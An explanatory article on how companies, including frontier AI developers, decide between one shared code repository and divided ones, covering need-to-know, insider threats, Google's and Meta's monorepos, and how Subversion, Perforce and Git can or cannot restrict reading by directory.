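# One shared codebase or divided repositories: source code access and need-to-know at AI developers

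## Repositories, read access and need-to-know

Some large technology companies keep almost all their source code in one shared repository that nearly every engineer can search. Others divide it by project and open each part only to the people whose work requires it. The choice affects how fast engineers work and how much code a dishonest employee, or a thief using an employee's account, can quickly copy.

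The choice between one shared codebase and divided repositories matters more for companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable models of their time, than for most others. Their source code may hold algorithmic secrets, which are unpublished methods that let a developer train or run a model better or more cheaply. These companies have to decide who should be able to read which code, and weigh the drawbacks of each option.

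### One small project

An invented company has forty engineers who make a cooking app. Its code is divided into four projects. `recipes` is the app itself, `shopping` turns a recipe into a shopping list, `units` converts grams into ounces, and `ranking` holds the formula that decides which recipe a customer sees first. Four engineers maintain `ranking`, which competitors would like to have, while `units` has no commercial value.

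A repository stores source code together with the history of its changes. When Ana, an engineer, corrects a rounding mistake in `units`, she saves the correction to the repository as a commit, a recorded change in that history. Most programmers do this with a program named Git. *How Git is different*, Zulip's guide for contributors to its open-source chat program, explains that Git takes a snapshot of the whole project at each commit and links to its existing copy of any file that did not change. Anyone who has the repository can therefore go back to the code as it stood before Ana's correction.

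To work on the code, an engineer usually copies the repository to their own machine. In Git this copy is called a clone, and according to the Git manual it includes every version of every file by default. The manual presents this as a convenience, since nearly any engineer's clone can restore the repository if the server's disk fails. But it also makes secrets harder to protect, because anyone allowed to clone the repository can in effect read its history. If the `ranking` team committed an early formula by mistake and deleted it the next day, every later clone would still contain the formula unless someone had rewritten the history.

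A dependency is code that other code needs to work. `recipes` depends on `shopping` and `ranking`, and both of those depend on `units` (`ranking` compares portion sizes). A build turns source code into a program a machine can run. Kuefler suggests in *Build Systems and Build Philosophy*, a chapter of Google's book on software engineering, that managing dependencies is perhaps the most fundamental job of build software.

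Building the cooking app requires `ranking`, so some machine has to read its source code even if most employees may not. The engineers on `recipes` don't need the source, because the `ranking` team can give them a compiled version that runs normally but is hard for a person to read. A company that wants to restrict reading depends heavily on engineers being able to use code this way, though a determined reader could still learn something by taking the compiled version apart.

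### Monorepo and multi-repo

The cooking company can put its four projects into one repository or into four. A monorepo is one repository that holds the code of many projects, usually with shared tools. Jaspan, Jorde and colleagues (2018), in *Advantages and Disadvantages of a Monolithic Repository*, a case study of Google carried out almost entirely by Google's own staff, give it five properties:

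- Centralization: one repository contains multiple projects. The four directories sit side by side.
- Visibility: all engineers in the organization can view and search the code. Someone on `shopping` can open `ranking`.
- Synchronization: engineers commit to the newest version of the code, known as the head, so Ana's correction is available to everybody at once.
- Completeness: a project builds only from dependencies that are also in the repository, at whatever version stands at the head. Nobody can hold on to last month's `units`.
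- Standardization: everybody builds, tests, browses and reviews code with one shared set of tools.

In a multi-repo arrangement, each project has its own repository. The cooking company would have four, each with its own history. The teams could still agree on shared tools, but Jaspan and colleagues say this is rare in practice because nothing enforces it. Each team also decides when to adopt a new version of someone else's code, which gives it stability. The version of `units` that `shopping` uses does not change until the `shopping` team is ready.

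The drawback is a problem programmers call the diamond dependency. Suppose `ranking` still requires last month's `units`, while `shopping` already requires Ana's corrected version. `recipes` needs both `ranking` and `shopping`, so it needs two versions of `units` at once and usually can't be built. *Why Google Stores Billions of Lines of Code in a Single Repository* (Potvin and Levenberg, 2016) describes avoiding this problem as a notable advantage of Google's arrangement.

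None of this concerns how the finished program is put together. Jaspan and colleagues point out that Linux is one monolithic piece of software but not a monorepo. Google's monorepo holds many separate programs.

### Storage and reading are separate choices

Four of the five properties describe how engineers store, version and build code, while visibility describes who may read it. Potvin and Levenberg leave visibility out of their short definition, which requires only a central repository in which everyone works on the latest version. That definition is more useful here because a company can keep a single repository and restrict access to part of it, or keep hundreds and leave them all open. Even Google would not meet a strict visibility requirement, since Jaspan and colleagues claim only that almost all of its code is visible to almost all of its engineers. It is therefore best to use "monorepo"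 only for the way a company stores its code, and to describe read access separately.

Read permission is the right to see a file's contents, as distinct from the right to change them. Systems usually grant it through an access control list, which *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines as a list of the "principals" that may have access to some object. A principal is whatever the system grants rights to, in practice an account belonging to a person or to a program such as the build server. Systems often grant read and write rights separately. Google's engineers can read nearly all of the company's code, but a change goes in only after a code owner, a person responsible for that directory, approves it.

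Two ways of storing code and two ways of opening it make four combinations. For the cooking company they look like this:

| | All code open to all engineers | Some code closed |
|---|---|---|
| One repository | Open monorepo: forty engineers read all four directories | Monorepo with closed directories: forty engineers read three directories, and a short list of accounts reads `ranking` |
| A repository per project | Open multi-repo: four repositories, and forty engineers read each of them | Closed multi-repo: four repositories, each with its own list of readers |

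Google has the nearest well-documented example of an open monorepo, though parts of it are closed. Potvin and Levenberg report that all full-time engineers can see over 99% of the files, while access control lists on individual files can restrict important configuration and business-critical algorithms. They write that the model would not work well for organizations in which large parts of the code are private or hidden between groups. They offer this judgment at the end of an article about one very open company, and they did not study a closed one. An AI developer that wanted to close a tenth of its code would fall somewhere between Google and the organizations they consider unsuited to the model.

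Open-source projects on GitHub, a public hosting site, are the clearest example of an open multi-repo arrangement, since each project has its own repository that anyone may read. A company can also combine a large shared repository with separate ones. Google keeps its Android code in more than 800 Git repositories outside its main one, and Potvin and Levenberg attribute this to work with outside partners and open-source contributors.

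The closed multi-repo is the hardest arrangement to document, perhaps because companies that hide code from their own staff have little desire to publish how they do it. Some companies evidently work this way. When Google engineers told Jaspan and colleagues about the benefits of multi-repo codebases at earlier employers, ten of their answers fell under "privacy", though the paper names no employer. Among large companies, Apple is the obvious candidate because of its reputation for dividing code and teams.

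Two companies with identical access lists today may still treat a new directory differently. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend that a system deny access by default and list the exceptions, because this makes mistakes easier to find. An engineer who is wrongly refused access will complain, and someone will fix the error, whereas one who is wrongly admitted has no reason to report it or even notice. A monorepo with a few closed directories usually does the opposite, leaving each new directory open until someone remembers to close it.

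The argument is good on security grounds, but it leaves out the day lost by the engineer who was wrongly refused access. Saltzer and Schroeder partly account for this with another principle, that protection must be easy enough to use that people apply it routinely and correctly.

### Need-to-know, least privilege and secrecy

Need-to-know is the rule that a person may see information only if their present work requires it. The phrase comes from government. NIST, the US standards agency, gives the official American wording in its glossary entry *need-to-know*, which defines the term as an authorized holder's decision that a prospective recipient requires access to specific information to carry out official duties. The decision therefore covers particular information rather than a whole category. If Ben from `shopping` asks to read `ranking`, the company may trust him completely and still say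 no, because his current work doesn't require it.

Government also treats trust and need as separate tests. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with US security clearances, notes that a clearance does not entitle its holder to all classified information. Some of it is held in compartments, which are open only to people who have been individually admitted.

Least privilege is a broader principle than need-to-know, and people often confuse the two. In Saltzer and Schroeder's formulation, every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", and they give the military need-to-know rule as one example. Privileges include the right to change, delete or run a file, or to give others access to it. If a member of the `ranking` team who needs to read the formula can also delete the repository, the company has followed need-to-know but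 violated least privilege. A company that lets everybody read everything but carefully controls every change satisfies much of least privilege without applying need-to-know at all.

Saltzer and Schroeder sort security violations into unauthorized release of information, unauthorized modification, and unauthorized denial of use. Need-to-know bears mainly on release.

Not everyone uses the terms this way. One definition collected in Fraunhofer's *Need To Know* treats them as the same idea, but generally applies need-to-know to people and least privilege to processes (running programs). By that definition, Ben and the build server would fall under different rules when requesting to read the same file. Since one access control list governs both, the older, wider sense of least privilege is easier to work with.

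Need-to-know also differs from secrecy towards outsiders, because it restricts access among a company's own employees. A company can keep its code secret and still open it to all employees, as Google nearly does with its main repository.

### Insiders

Those lines matter only if some colleagues, or some of their accounts, are a danger. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, defines an insider as anyone who has or had authorized access to, or knowledge of, an organization's resources, including contractors, vendors and people who have left. The agency lists carelessness and accidents alongside theft and sabotage, and one of its examples of an accident is an employee opening an infected attachment in a phishing email. Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026) reports that CISA has added material on artificial intelligence and access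 control.

CISA's scheme has no separate type for an account that someone else has taken over. An employee who opens a malicious attachment is an accidental insider, and the thief who then logs in as that employee is presumably an outsider. For source code, it makes more sense to call both of them insiders, because the access control list contains accounts, and a thief with an employee's account can read exactly what that employee can read. Saltzer and Schroeder already thought the biggest complication in protecting a shared computer was that the "intruder" may be an otherwise legitimate user.

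If the cooking company's repository is open, a thief who controls any one of forty accounts can copy `ranking`. If only the four engineers who maintain `ranking` can read it, a thief who gets hold of a random account has a one in ten chance of being able to copy it.

That ratio overstates the protection the restriction gives. The build server also has to read `ranking`, so its account is worth stealing, as is the account of anyone who can edit the list. Saltzer and Schroeder make this point with a user called O'Hara, whose access to a file depends also on whether he can change the rule about who may reach it, and on whether he can change who may change that rule. A thief who knows the company will also target the four people on the list instead of picking an account at random, and the list gives no protection if the thief is one of the four.

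Revoking access to a file does not remove copies already made. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder described systems that keep some control over information after releasing it, which they called putting strings on information, and found such systems rare and incomplete. An ordinary clone gives the company no such control. If the company removes Ben from the access list, he can fetch nothing new, but everything he cloned last week is still on his laptop. The company therefore has to restrict access before an engineer reads the code, which means that somebody must judge in advance what each engineer will need.

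Whenever that judgment is wrong, it slows down the thirty-six engineers without access. When the app shows recipes in a strange order, an engineer on `recipes` cannot open `ranking` to see why, and has to write to the four and wait. This is a small nuisance with one formula and four maintainers. At an AI developer, a large share of the technical staff may work with the training code every week, so nearly everyone who works there could need access to it.

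## How Google and Meta share one codebase

Google and Meta both keep most of their code in very large shared repositories and let nearly all their engineers read it. Engineers at both companies have described, mostly with approval, how this works and what a company gains from it. Their accounts also give some idea of what happens when part of the code has to stay closed.

### Google's Piper

Google has worked from a single repository since 1999. For more than ten years it kept that repository on one machine running Perforce, a version control system, which is software that stores code and its history. According to Potvin and Levenberg's *Why Google Stores Billions of Lines of Code in a Single Repository*, Google outgrew this setup, experimented for several years, found no commercial or open-source system that could handle the repository, and wrote its own. Its system, Piper, spreads the repository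 over ten data centers.

In January 2015 Piper held about a billion files and 86 terabytes of data. Nine million of the files were unique source files, with about two billion lines of code. The rest included copies made for releases, deleted files, configuration, documentation and data. More than 25,000 developers used the repository. On a typical workday they committed 16,000 changes, and automated systems committed another 24,000.

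The repository is too large to copy to a laptop, so most engineers reach Piper through Clients in the Cloud (CitC), which shows the whole repository as ordinary folders on the engineer's machine while the files stay on Google's servers. When an engineer edits a file, CitC stores the edited version in a personal online workspace and shows it in place of the original. Potvin and Levenberg report that an average workspace contained fewer than ten files, although its owner could browse the entire repository. More than 80% of Piper's users worked this way, and the others could keep a workspace on their own machine.

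Almost everyone at Google works on the latest version of the code, so the company creates branches, or separate lines of development, mainly for releases. A team building a new feature normally puts the unfinished code into the shared tree next to the old code and uses a setting, or flag, to keep it switched off. Colleagues can therefore read the code long before customers can use the feature. CitC also lets developers look at each other's uncommitted work.

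The Chrome team, like the Android team, uses Git instead of Piper. Potvin and Levenberg report that Google considered moving the rest of its code to Git but decided against it, because it would have had to split that code into thousands of repositories to keep cloning fast enough.

### Who can read Google's code

Besides access control lists on files, Piper's main security features are a log of every file read and write and a way for administrators to purge files committed by mistake.

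Administrators can combine purging and logging when an engineer commits a file that contains a password. They remove the file from Piper and then check the log to see whether anyone opened it first. If nobody did, they need to do nothing more; otherwise, they know whom to ask. This is much harder with Git, because the server has no record of whether a colleague who cloned the repository in the meantime ever looked at the file.

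The logs are probably less useful against a thief. Piper receives billions of read requests a day, mostly from the machines that build and test code. Engineers also have good reasons to open unfamiliar files, so a person gathering secrets slowly may look much like someone doing ordinary work. Potvin and Levenberg mention the read logs only as a way to check, after an accident, who saw a file.

The article's figure of over 99% of files visible to all full-time engineers does not show how much source code is restricted. One percent of a billion files is ten million, slightly more than the number of unique source files in the whole repository. The figure would therefore still hold if Google restricted a large part of its source code, although the article makes clear that only a small set of highly confidential code is under tighter control. The percentage also doesn't measure the value of the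 restricted files, since an important algorithm may fit in a handful of them. It covers only full-time engineers, so it doesn't show what contractors could read.

Google does not appear to have published a newer percentage, but its engineers have continued to describe the code as open. *Software Engineering at Google* (Henderson, 2017) says that all the company's software engineers could access most of the code, except for separate projects such as Android and some "high-value or security-critical" code with tighter read access. *Instruction Set Migration at Warehouse Scale* (Christopher, Crossan and colleagues, 2025) says that anyone can build and test any code in the repository. This is a passing remark in a paper about moving software to new processors, and it doesn't show that Google has opened its restricted files.

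*Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (Kini, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) still describes a single repository of billions of lines. It reports a test of an AI model for Google's programmers with 29,000 active users, which suggests that at least as many people have access to the code as in 2015. These statements concern the codebase in general, and access to the code behind Google's Gemini models may be narrower.

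### Changing a library and all its callers at once

The main technical argument for a shared tree is that it avoids the diamond dependency, the problem that would stop the cooking company from building `recipes`. Potvin and Levenberg label the four pieces of code A to D. A depends on B and C, but B requires version D.1 of D and C requires version D.2.

To see why the build fails, suppose D contains a function that converts a weight into grams. The function takes only the weight in D.1, but it also takes the unit in D.2 because the team that maintains C needs to handle pounds as well as ounces. The team that maintains B has not updated its code and still supplies only the weight.

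A program normally contains one copy of D. If A's team builds with D.1, C's call to the function fails because it passes a second input, and if they build with D.2, B's call fails because it leaves that input out. No change to A itself will help, so A's team can only wait for B's team to move to D.2 or persuade C's team to return to D.1. Meanwhile, D's maintainers have to keep D.1 working for as long as anyone uses it.

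In a shared tree, D's maintainer can avoid the problem:

1. She searches the whole tree for calls to the function and finds the ones in B and C.
2. She changes the function in D and, in the same workspace, adds the unit to every call.
3. The build system rebuilds and tests the code that depends on D, including A.
4. The owners of the affected directories review her edits.
5. All the edits enter the repository as one commit.

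Programmers call such a change atomic because it takes effect completely or not at all. The repository never contains the new D with the old calls.

This moves the work from the people who use D to the person who changes it. She has to understand code that other teams wrote, and those teams have to review edits they didn't ask for. This became a burden at Google, and in 2013 the company introduced a formal review of large-scale changes to weigh the benefit of each change against the reviewers' time.

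Changing a library function with thousands of callers in a single commit is rarely practical, so Google makes the change in two phases with a tool named Rosie. The maintainer adds the new function beside the old one, so that nothing breaks, and prepares one huge edit that moves every caller to the new function. Rosie divides the edit by directory, tests the pieces separately, sends each to the directory's owners, and commits it once they approve. The maintainer then deletes the old function, after a program has confirmed that no callers remain, which it can do because all the code is in one place. The change is not strictly atomic, because both functions exist during the migration.

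Google's move from x86 chips to a mix of x86 and Arm shows how far this can go. Most of its software ran on x86, and it wanted that software to run on Arm too. Christopher and colleagues analyzed 38,156 commits from the project, which had covered about 30,000 software packages when they wrote. Google began with a few large systems, such as its Spanner database, and held weekly meetings with the teams that used them. More than 100,000 packages remained after that. The project's members considered it impractical even to talk to each team, so they automated most of the work, and Google could approve low-risk changes centrally without asking the teams.

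### Meta's repository

Meta chose the same model and also had to build its own tools for it. According to Kadluczka's *What it is like to work in Meta's (Facebook's) monorepo*, a 2013 simulation suggested that basic Git commands would take 45 minutes within a few years if the repository kept growing. Git's developers had no interest in changing it to support a repository that large. The developers of Mercurial, a similar system, were more receptive, so Meta, then called Facebook, adopted Mercurial and rebuilt much of it.

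That work became Sapling. Meta's *Sapling* (2022) describes the system as serving tens of thousands of developers on a repository with tens of millions of files and tens of millions of commits. Meta ruled out splitting the repository because a split would have made dependencies harder to manage and broad changes slower to make.

*Sapling SCM*, the project's own overview, lists three components: the Sapling client, where developers type commands; Mononoke, the server; and EdenFS, a virtual file system. EdenFS serves roughly the same purpose as Google's CitC, fetching files to the developer's machine only when something opens them.

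When a developer clones the repository, Sapling downloads only a few megabytes outlining its history, then fetches individual commits as the developer needs them. Meta (2022) says that EdenFS lets users open any file without keeping a list of the files they want. This design is meant for speed, but it also means that a stolen Meta laptop, unlike a stolen Git clone, should contain mainly the files its owner has opened, plus some that the software fetched in advance. The thief can download the rest if the owner's account still works.

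Meta has never kept all its code in one place. In a podcast recorded in August 2023 and republished by Meta (2026), the host said the company had two monorepos. One held the website's code and the other held nearly everything else, and there were also many small repositories. Katherine Zak, a software engineer on the podcast, described the systems Meta needed to copy files from one monorepo to the other and the difficulty of remembering which copy was authoritative.

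More recently, *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports that most of Meta's code is in a single monorepo, and Meta's *Branching in a Sapling Monorepo* (2025) describes tools for bringing in Git repositories that are still outside it.

The second of these also describes an exception to the one-version rule. Some teams have to maintain several versions of their code, and many used to copy a directory, edit the copy, and move every later correction across by hand. Sapling now records where a copied directory came from and can merge changes between the copies. Developers whose program depends on code with two such versions choose one when they build it. Meta can therefore have both D.1 and D.2 from the earlier example in its tree, though a single version remains the default and everybody can at least see that the second one exists.

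Meta's engineers describe its code as open for reading by default. Kadluczka, who worked there when he published his account in 2024, writes that any developer at the company can search the code, read it and check its history. In the podcast, Zak said "Everything is open" while listing the difficulties of a monorepo. In her example, an engineer writes a function for her own team, other teams find it and start to use it, and she has hundreds of calls to update when she wants to change it.

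Meta has also been looser than Google about who may change code. Both engineers on the podcast said that Meta had no owner files, so any engineer with the necessary permissions could approve any other engineer's change. Some teams with sensitive code, such as the network team, asked for a rule that their own members must approve changes. Meta instead asks the owning team to review a change after it enters the repository, if neither the author nor the reviewer belongs to that team.

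Meta seems to have published very little about closed directories, and it has given no percentage to compare with Google's. Zak mentions permissions, which indicates that engineers don't all have the same rights, but she gives no details. Kadluczka discusses monorepos in general and doesn't explain what Meta does. He notes that companies often have sensitive code that only selected developers should see, and he calls enforcing this inside a monorepo "problematic". He doesn't consider separate repositories ideal either, since the sensitive projects may depend on infrastructure that the monorepo already provides. None of these descriptions deals specifically with Meta's AI laboratory, which may have stricter rules.

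### What a closed directory breaks

Potvin and Levenberg's warning about codebases with large hidden parts is consistent with Kadluczka's remark. But like them, he was writing from a very open company whose arrangement he liked, so the evidence for the claim has to come from how such codebases work.

Some benefits of a shared tree don't require people to read each other's code. A company can store everything in one place, keep one version of each library, and have its build machines test every change against all the code that depends on it.

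Updating every caller, by contrast, depends on which code is closed. If D is closed, its maintainers can still find the calls in B and C, which are open, and update them together with D in one atomic change. But the people who work on B and C can't read D's code when something goes wrong, so they will need good documentation. That could be a problem at Google, where Potvin and Levenberg observed that some teams write no separate user documentation and expect other developers to read the code.

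If B is closed, it does not. In the cooking company, `ranking` is closed and uses `units`, which Ana maintains. She wants to change a function in `units`. She can update `shopping` herself, but she cannot see how `ranking` calls the function, so when her change fails the tests, she has to ask the `ranking` team for help. The obvious solution is to do Rosie's two phases by hand. Ana adds the new function, the `ranking` team switches to it when they have time, and then Ana deletes the old one. This takes a few messages and perhaps a week.

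Having to negotiate changes is tolerable with one closed directory, and Google evidently manages with a small number of closed files. If half the directories were closed, Ana would have to negotiate most of her changes, and the company would have the delays of multiple repositories as well as the expense of running a monorepo. The warning about large hidden parts therefore seems right, though nobody has shown where the limit is. At a company like Google, if a tenth of the 30,000 packages had been closed to the Arm project, the project would have had to contact the teams responsible for about 3,000 packages.

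Even that may overstate the difficulty, because Christopher and colleagues found that 84% of the commits in the Arm project changed build files and similar configuration, and only about 1% changed the code itself. If a company left a closed project's build files open, a central team could do most of such a migration without reading the source. This would not help Ana, because the calls she needs to change are in the source.

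Training code at an AI developer is probably more like `ranking` than like `units`. It uses many shared libraries, such as those for storing data and moving it between machines, and comparatively little other software depends on it. If the company restricts access to this code, the engineers who maintain those libraries can no longer see how one of the libraries' most important users calls them.

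## How version control systems restrict reading by directory

To restrict who can read `ranking` inside a shared repository, a company needs a version control system that can give an engineer some directories and withhold others. Subversion and Perforce, two older systems that keep history on a central server, do this with a short file of rules. Git has no such rules, and the way it names and copies files would make them hard to add. Companies that use Git have to store restricted code elsewhere or hide it by other means.

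### Path rules on a central server

In a centralized version control system, an engineer's machine requests files from the server by path (the directory and file name). The server checks the requesting account against the rule for that path, then sends the file or denies the request. The history stays on the server, so the machine receives little beyond the versions it requested. Google's Piper applies the same principle, with access control lists on individual files.

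An administrator of the cooking company's Subversion server could write these rules:

```
[groups]
ranking-team = carla, emeka, fatima, jonas

[/]
* = rw

[/ranking]
* =
@ranking-team = rw
build = r
```

Here `rw` means read and write, `r` means read only, `*` means everybody, and `build` is the build server's account.

When Carla, who works on `ranking`, requests `/ranking/formula.py`, the server finds no section for that file, so it moves up to the section for `/ranking`. Two lines there apply to her, one giving everybody no access and one giving her group `rw`. Subversion combines the permissions from all lines that apply, so she has `rw` and the server sends the file.

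Ben, from `shopping`, makes the same request, and the server again uses the section for `/ranking`. The only line there that applies to him gives him no access, so the server refuses. The rule that opens the top directory to everybody doesn't apply, because the more specific path takes precedence.

If the administrator had forgotten the line `* =`, no rule for `/ranking` would apply to Ben, so the server would use the top directory's rules, which let him in. The administrator can also forget the setting that gives the server the location of the rules. Without it, the server does no path-based checking, according to the Subversion server's manual page in Ubuntu Linux.

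Perforce, the commercial system that Google used before Piper, keeps its rules in a protections table:

```
write  group  engineers     *         //depot/...
list   user   *             *        -//depot/ranking/...
write  group  ranking-team  *         //depot/ranking/...
read   user   build         10.0.0.5  //depot/ranking/...
super  user   alice         *         //...
```

Each line of a Perforce protections table gives an access level, a user or group, the network address the request must come from, and a path. Three dots stand for everything beneath a directory, and a minus sign removes access. According to Perforce's *How protections are implemented*, the most permissive matching line applies if no matching line has a minus sign. Otherwise, the last matching line applies.

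Carla belongs to both groups. The first line grants her access to the whole depot (Perforce's name for its store of files), the second removes her access to `ranking`, and the third restores it. The third line is the last one that matches her, so she can read the formula. Only the first two lines match Ben, so the server denies him access to it.

The order of the lines therefore matters. If the administrator swapped the second and third lines, the `ranking` team would lose access. A misplaced line can also give someone unintended access. In one of Perforce's own examples, a line closes a directory to a group, but a later line gives one member, Maria, write access to everything when she connects from certain addresses, so she can read the closed directory from there.

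According to Perforce's *p4 protect*, a user with `list` access can see file names and other information about files but needs `read` access to see their contents. The table above removes both, so Ben cannot see even the names of the files in `ranking`. A company could instead remove only `read`, which would let him see that `formula.py` exists and work out who to ask about it.

An administrator can let the `ranking` team manage the rules for its own directory. This saves the administrator work but makes more accounts useful to an attacker. A newly installed Perforce server is even more exposed because it treats every user as a superuser until someone edits the protections table. That person then becomes the superuser, and everyone else gets write access to all files.

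Path rules can also slow a system down. Subversion normally copies a directory tree, for example to start a branch, in the same short time whatever the tree's size. But if some paths in the tree may be closed, the server must check every path before copying, according to the Apache Subversion project's account of path rules. Some versions of the checking code do this more efficiently.

### Why Git has no equivalent

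In 2018, the chip maker AMD considered moving from Perforce to one large Git repository, but it needed to restrict who could read parts of the repository. In *git, monorepos, and access control*, Coiner (2018) told Git's developers that US export law prevented some AMD employees from seeing its processor core designs, and that some outside companies shared data on condition that only certain employees see it. He asked whether Git could restrict reading by directory. The developers thought the request was reasonable but a bad match for Git.

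Git stores a project as three main kinds of object. A blob holds the contents of one file, without its name. A tree lists the name and hash of each item in one directory. A commit holds the hash of the top directory's tree, the hash of the previous commit, the author, the date and a message.

A hash is a fixed-length number that a program computes from some data. If the data changes at all, so does the hash, and Git uses it as the object's name. Real hashes are usually 40 characters long, but with invented four-character ones a small version of the cooking repository looks like this:

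```
commit a91f   top directory -> 5c20
tree   5c20   units -> 77be        ranking -> e304
tree   77be   convert.py -> 1d8a
tree   e304   formula.py -> c6f2
```

When Ana corrects `convert.py`, its blob gets a new hash. The tree for `units` contains that hash, so its own hash changes, as do the hashes of the top directory and the commit. The tree for `ranking` is still `e304`, and Git reuses it. A commit's hash therefore depends on every file beneath it and, through the previous commit's hash, on all earlier history.

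If Ben clones this repository, he gets all six objects and their older versions. If the server withheld `e304` and `c6f2` from him, he could in principle still do his job. To record a change to an open file, he has to compute a new hash for the top directory, which requires the hash `e304` but nothing beneath it.

This idea came up again when Hu (2022), in *Question*, asked the developers how to close directories such as `service` in a monorepo. Ævar Arnfjörð Bjarmason replied that a server could not distinguish a commit made this way from a normal one. He also wrote that when an object is missing, much of Git either stops with an error or behaves oddly. Another developer, Elijah Newren, pointed out that merging, comparing and searching old versions can all make Git read directories the engineer had left out of the working copy. Newren thought the code for closed directories would not be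 worth maintaining even if someone had already written it.

Restricting access is harder on the server than on the client. Git can download missing objects when a command needs them, but it requests them by hash. A request for `c6f2` doesn't include the name `ranking`, and neither does the object, because blobs and trees don't store their own names. As Thomas Guyot explained in the same discussion, the server would have to find out where each object appears in every revision before it could decide who may have it.

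The same Git object can also appear in several directories. If `units` and `ranking` contain the same license file, Git stores it once, so a single object belongs to both an open directory and a restricted one. A server could send any object that appears in a directory the reader is allowed to read, but it would have to search the history or keep a large extra index to find out which objects qualify.

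### What a hash gives away

A reader who knows a closed file's hash can test guesses about its contents, because Git computes the hash from only the contents, their length and the word "blob". Suppose `ranking` contains a file with the single line `price_weight = 0.35`, and Ben has learned its hash from an old directory listing. He can hash that line with each value from 0.00 to 0.99 and see which of the hundred hashes matches.

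Ben has to guess the file's exact contents, including every space. A file with ten such numbers would have 10^20 possible versions, far too many to try on a laptop. This method may work on a short configuration file, but not on ordinary source code. A directory's hash reveals less, because Ben would have to guess the name and contents of every file in it.

A hash may also be enough to get the file itself. Coiner recognized in his proposal that the server would give an object to anyone who supplied its hash, so the hashes of closed files would have to stay secret. But the scheme described above requires Ben to have the tree hash `e304`. If he could use it to request the tree, he would learn the hash of `formula.py` and could request that file too.

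Git's own documentation describes two further attacks, in a security note on its page about namespaces, a feature that presents one store of objects as several repositories:

1. Ben sends the server a branch that refers to a closed object. Git doesn't make him send the object, since the server already has it. The server now treats the object as part of his branch and sends it to him when he fetches the branch.
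2. Ben already has an open object that resembles the closed one. He asks the server for the open object, falsely claiming to have the closed one. To save bandwidth, the server sends only the differences between the two, which show him the parts they share.

Jeff King, a long-standing Git developer, told Coiner that an attacker could repeat the second trick with better and better guesses until they had the whole object. The server could refuse to use closed objects this way, but King expected other leaks of the same kind and saw no single place in Git to block them all. He warned that "one missed corner case renders the whole thing useless".

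Git's security note advises anyone with private data to protect that "your best option is to store it in another repository". It also says a company should not give someone access to one namespace unless it would trust them to read the entire repository. Git's developers left the page unchanged from version 2.32.1 to 2.53.0. Phabricator's developers accepted the same limit in their code hosting and review tool. They did not intend to give different views of one repository different permissions, so they planned to hide some branch names from users, knowing that a malicious user could still fetch the underlying commits.

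### Splitting the code instead

Submodules are the most direct way to follow Git's advice. A submodule is a pointer from one Git repository to a particular commit in another. The cooking company would move `ranking` into its own repository, and the main repository would hold only the hash of a `ranking` commit where the directory used to be. The server checks a user's account before sending anything from the second repository, so Carla can download the code and Ben can't.

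Ben can still see the commit's hash, but to guess the commit he would have to guess the files, author, time and message together. King thought this was obscure enough, and suggested that a company that was still worried could add a random number to each commit message.

Submodules are unpopular, however. If Carla changes `units` and `ranking` together, she has to commit to each repository and then move the pointer, so the change is no longer atomic. Johannes Schindelin, another developer in the 2018 discussion, said he often told people that friends don't let friends use submodules. Coiner objected that AMD's code was so large that it wanted a virtual file system, like the ones Google and Meta use, but the one available for Git did not support submodules.

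A manifest is a file that lists a set of repositories so that a tool can fetch them together. Google's Android team uses manifests with a tool called repo. Bjarmason wrote in 2018 that some Android repositories were closed to some Google employees or open only to certain partners. Google therefore split the code into separate repositories where it had to restrict reading, even though its main repository can restrict access to single files.

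Schindelin preferred to connect repositories outside Git. His team had split a project into more than 100 repositories. Each one published its compiled output to a central store, and other projects fetched the version they needed from there. He thought this might suit AMD because people who aren't allowed to read the source often need the compiled result anyway. The cooking company's `recipes` team would use `ranking` this way.

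Stefan Beller replied that such a team will eventually want to change two repositories at once. It may also encounter a bug that appears only when two new versions run together, with no easy way to search both histories for the cause. The diamond dependency can also return with compiled packages.

A company can also encrypt closed files in the shared repository and give the key only to people who may read them. Junio Hamano, who maintains Git, called this probably the only workaround that doesn't involve submodules. Everybody can still see the file names and the log of who changed them, and the repository grows quickly because Git can't store encrypted versions as small differences. Coiner thought AMD might accept the visible names. The developers did not discuss the risk of a stolen key. Every clone contains the encrypted files, so a thief who obtains the key can read their whole history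 from any stolen laptop.

### Filtered mirrors and hosting services

With a filtered mirror, the company keeps one full repository and gives people a copy with parts left out. Josh, an open-source program that runs between the engineer and the Git server, can present one directory as if it were a separate repository. An engineer clones that directory, edits it, and pushes changes back in the usual way. Newren recommended that Hu use Josh if the division between open and closed code would change, and submodules if it was fixed.

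Copybara, an open-source tool from Google, copies selected files from one repository to another and can modify them as it copies. Google built it to move code between internal and public repositories, but a company could also use it to maintain an internal copy that omits `ranking`.

Filtering solves the hash problem because the mirror has its own commits, whose hashes depend only on the files left in it. It doesn't control access on its own, so Ben must have no account on the full repository, and if the filter runs on request, as in Josh, the company has to control which filters he can ask for. If a filter removes files but keeps commit messages, Ben could still read anything Carla wrote about the formula in the message of a commit that changed both directories.

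A mirror without `ranking` also can't be used to build `recipes` unless the company supplies the compiled `ranking` separately. Josh can limit each build to the parts of the monorepo it needs, which would keep `ranking` off the machine that builds `shopping` but not off the one that builds `recipes`.

GitHub and GitLab, the best-known Git hosting services, give people roles for a repository or a group of repositories. Anyone whose role lets them read code in a repository can read all of its code. This fits Git's design and is simple to administer, but a company that wants forty different access boundaries needs at least forty repositories.

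Some commercial systems offer finer rules. Unity, which makes a game engine and sells a version control system, lets administrators set permissions for a user or group on a "secured path" and limit those permissions to certain branches. Meta's server, Mononoke, could apply such rules too, because its clients fetch files as engineers open them. Meta doesn't seem to have published an account of how it does this, if it does.

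### Where closed files still show

A reader who can't open a file may still learn about it elsewhere. Based on documentation available by 2026, the table compares a Subversion or Perforce server that has path rules with the arrangement Git's developers recommend.

| What a reader without access might see | Subversion | Perforce | Closed code in its own Git repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| File names | The closed directory's own name | Nothing if the rule removes `list`, all names if it removes only `read` | Only the name, address and commit hash of a submodule |
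| Description of a change to closed files | Hidden, but the revision number shows | Visible unless an administrator restricts it | Hidden |
| Description of a change to open and closed files together | Hidden | Visible, even after the usual restriction | Does not arise, since each repository has its own commits |
| Review comments, build logs and compiled programs | Depends on other tools | Depends on other tools | Depends on other tools |

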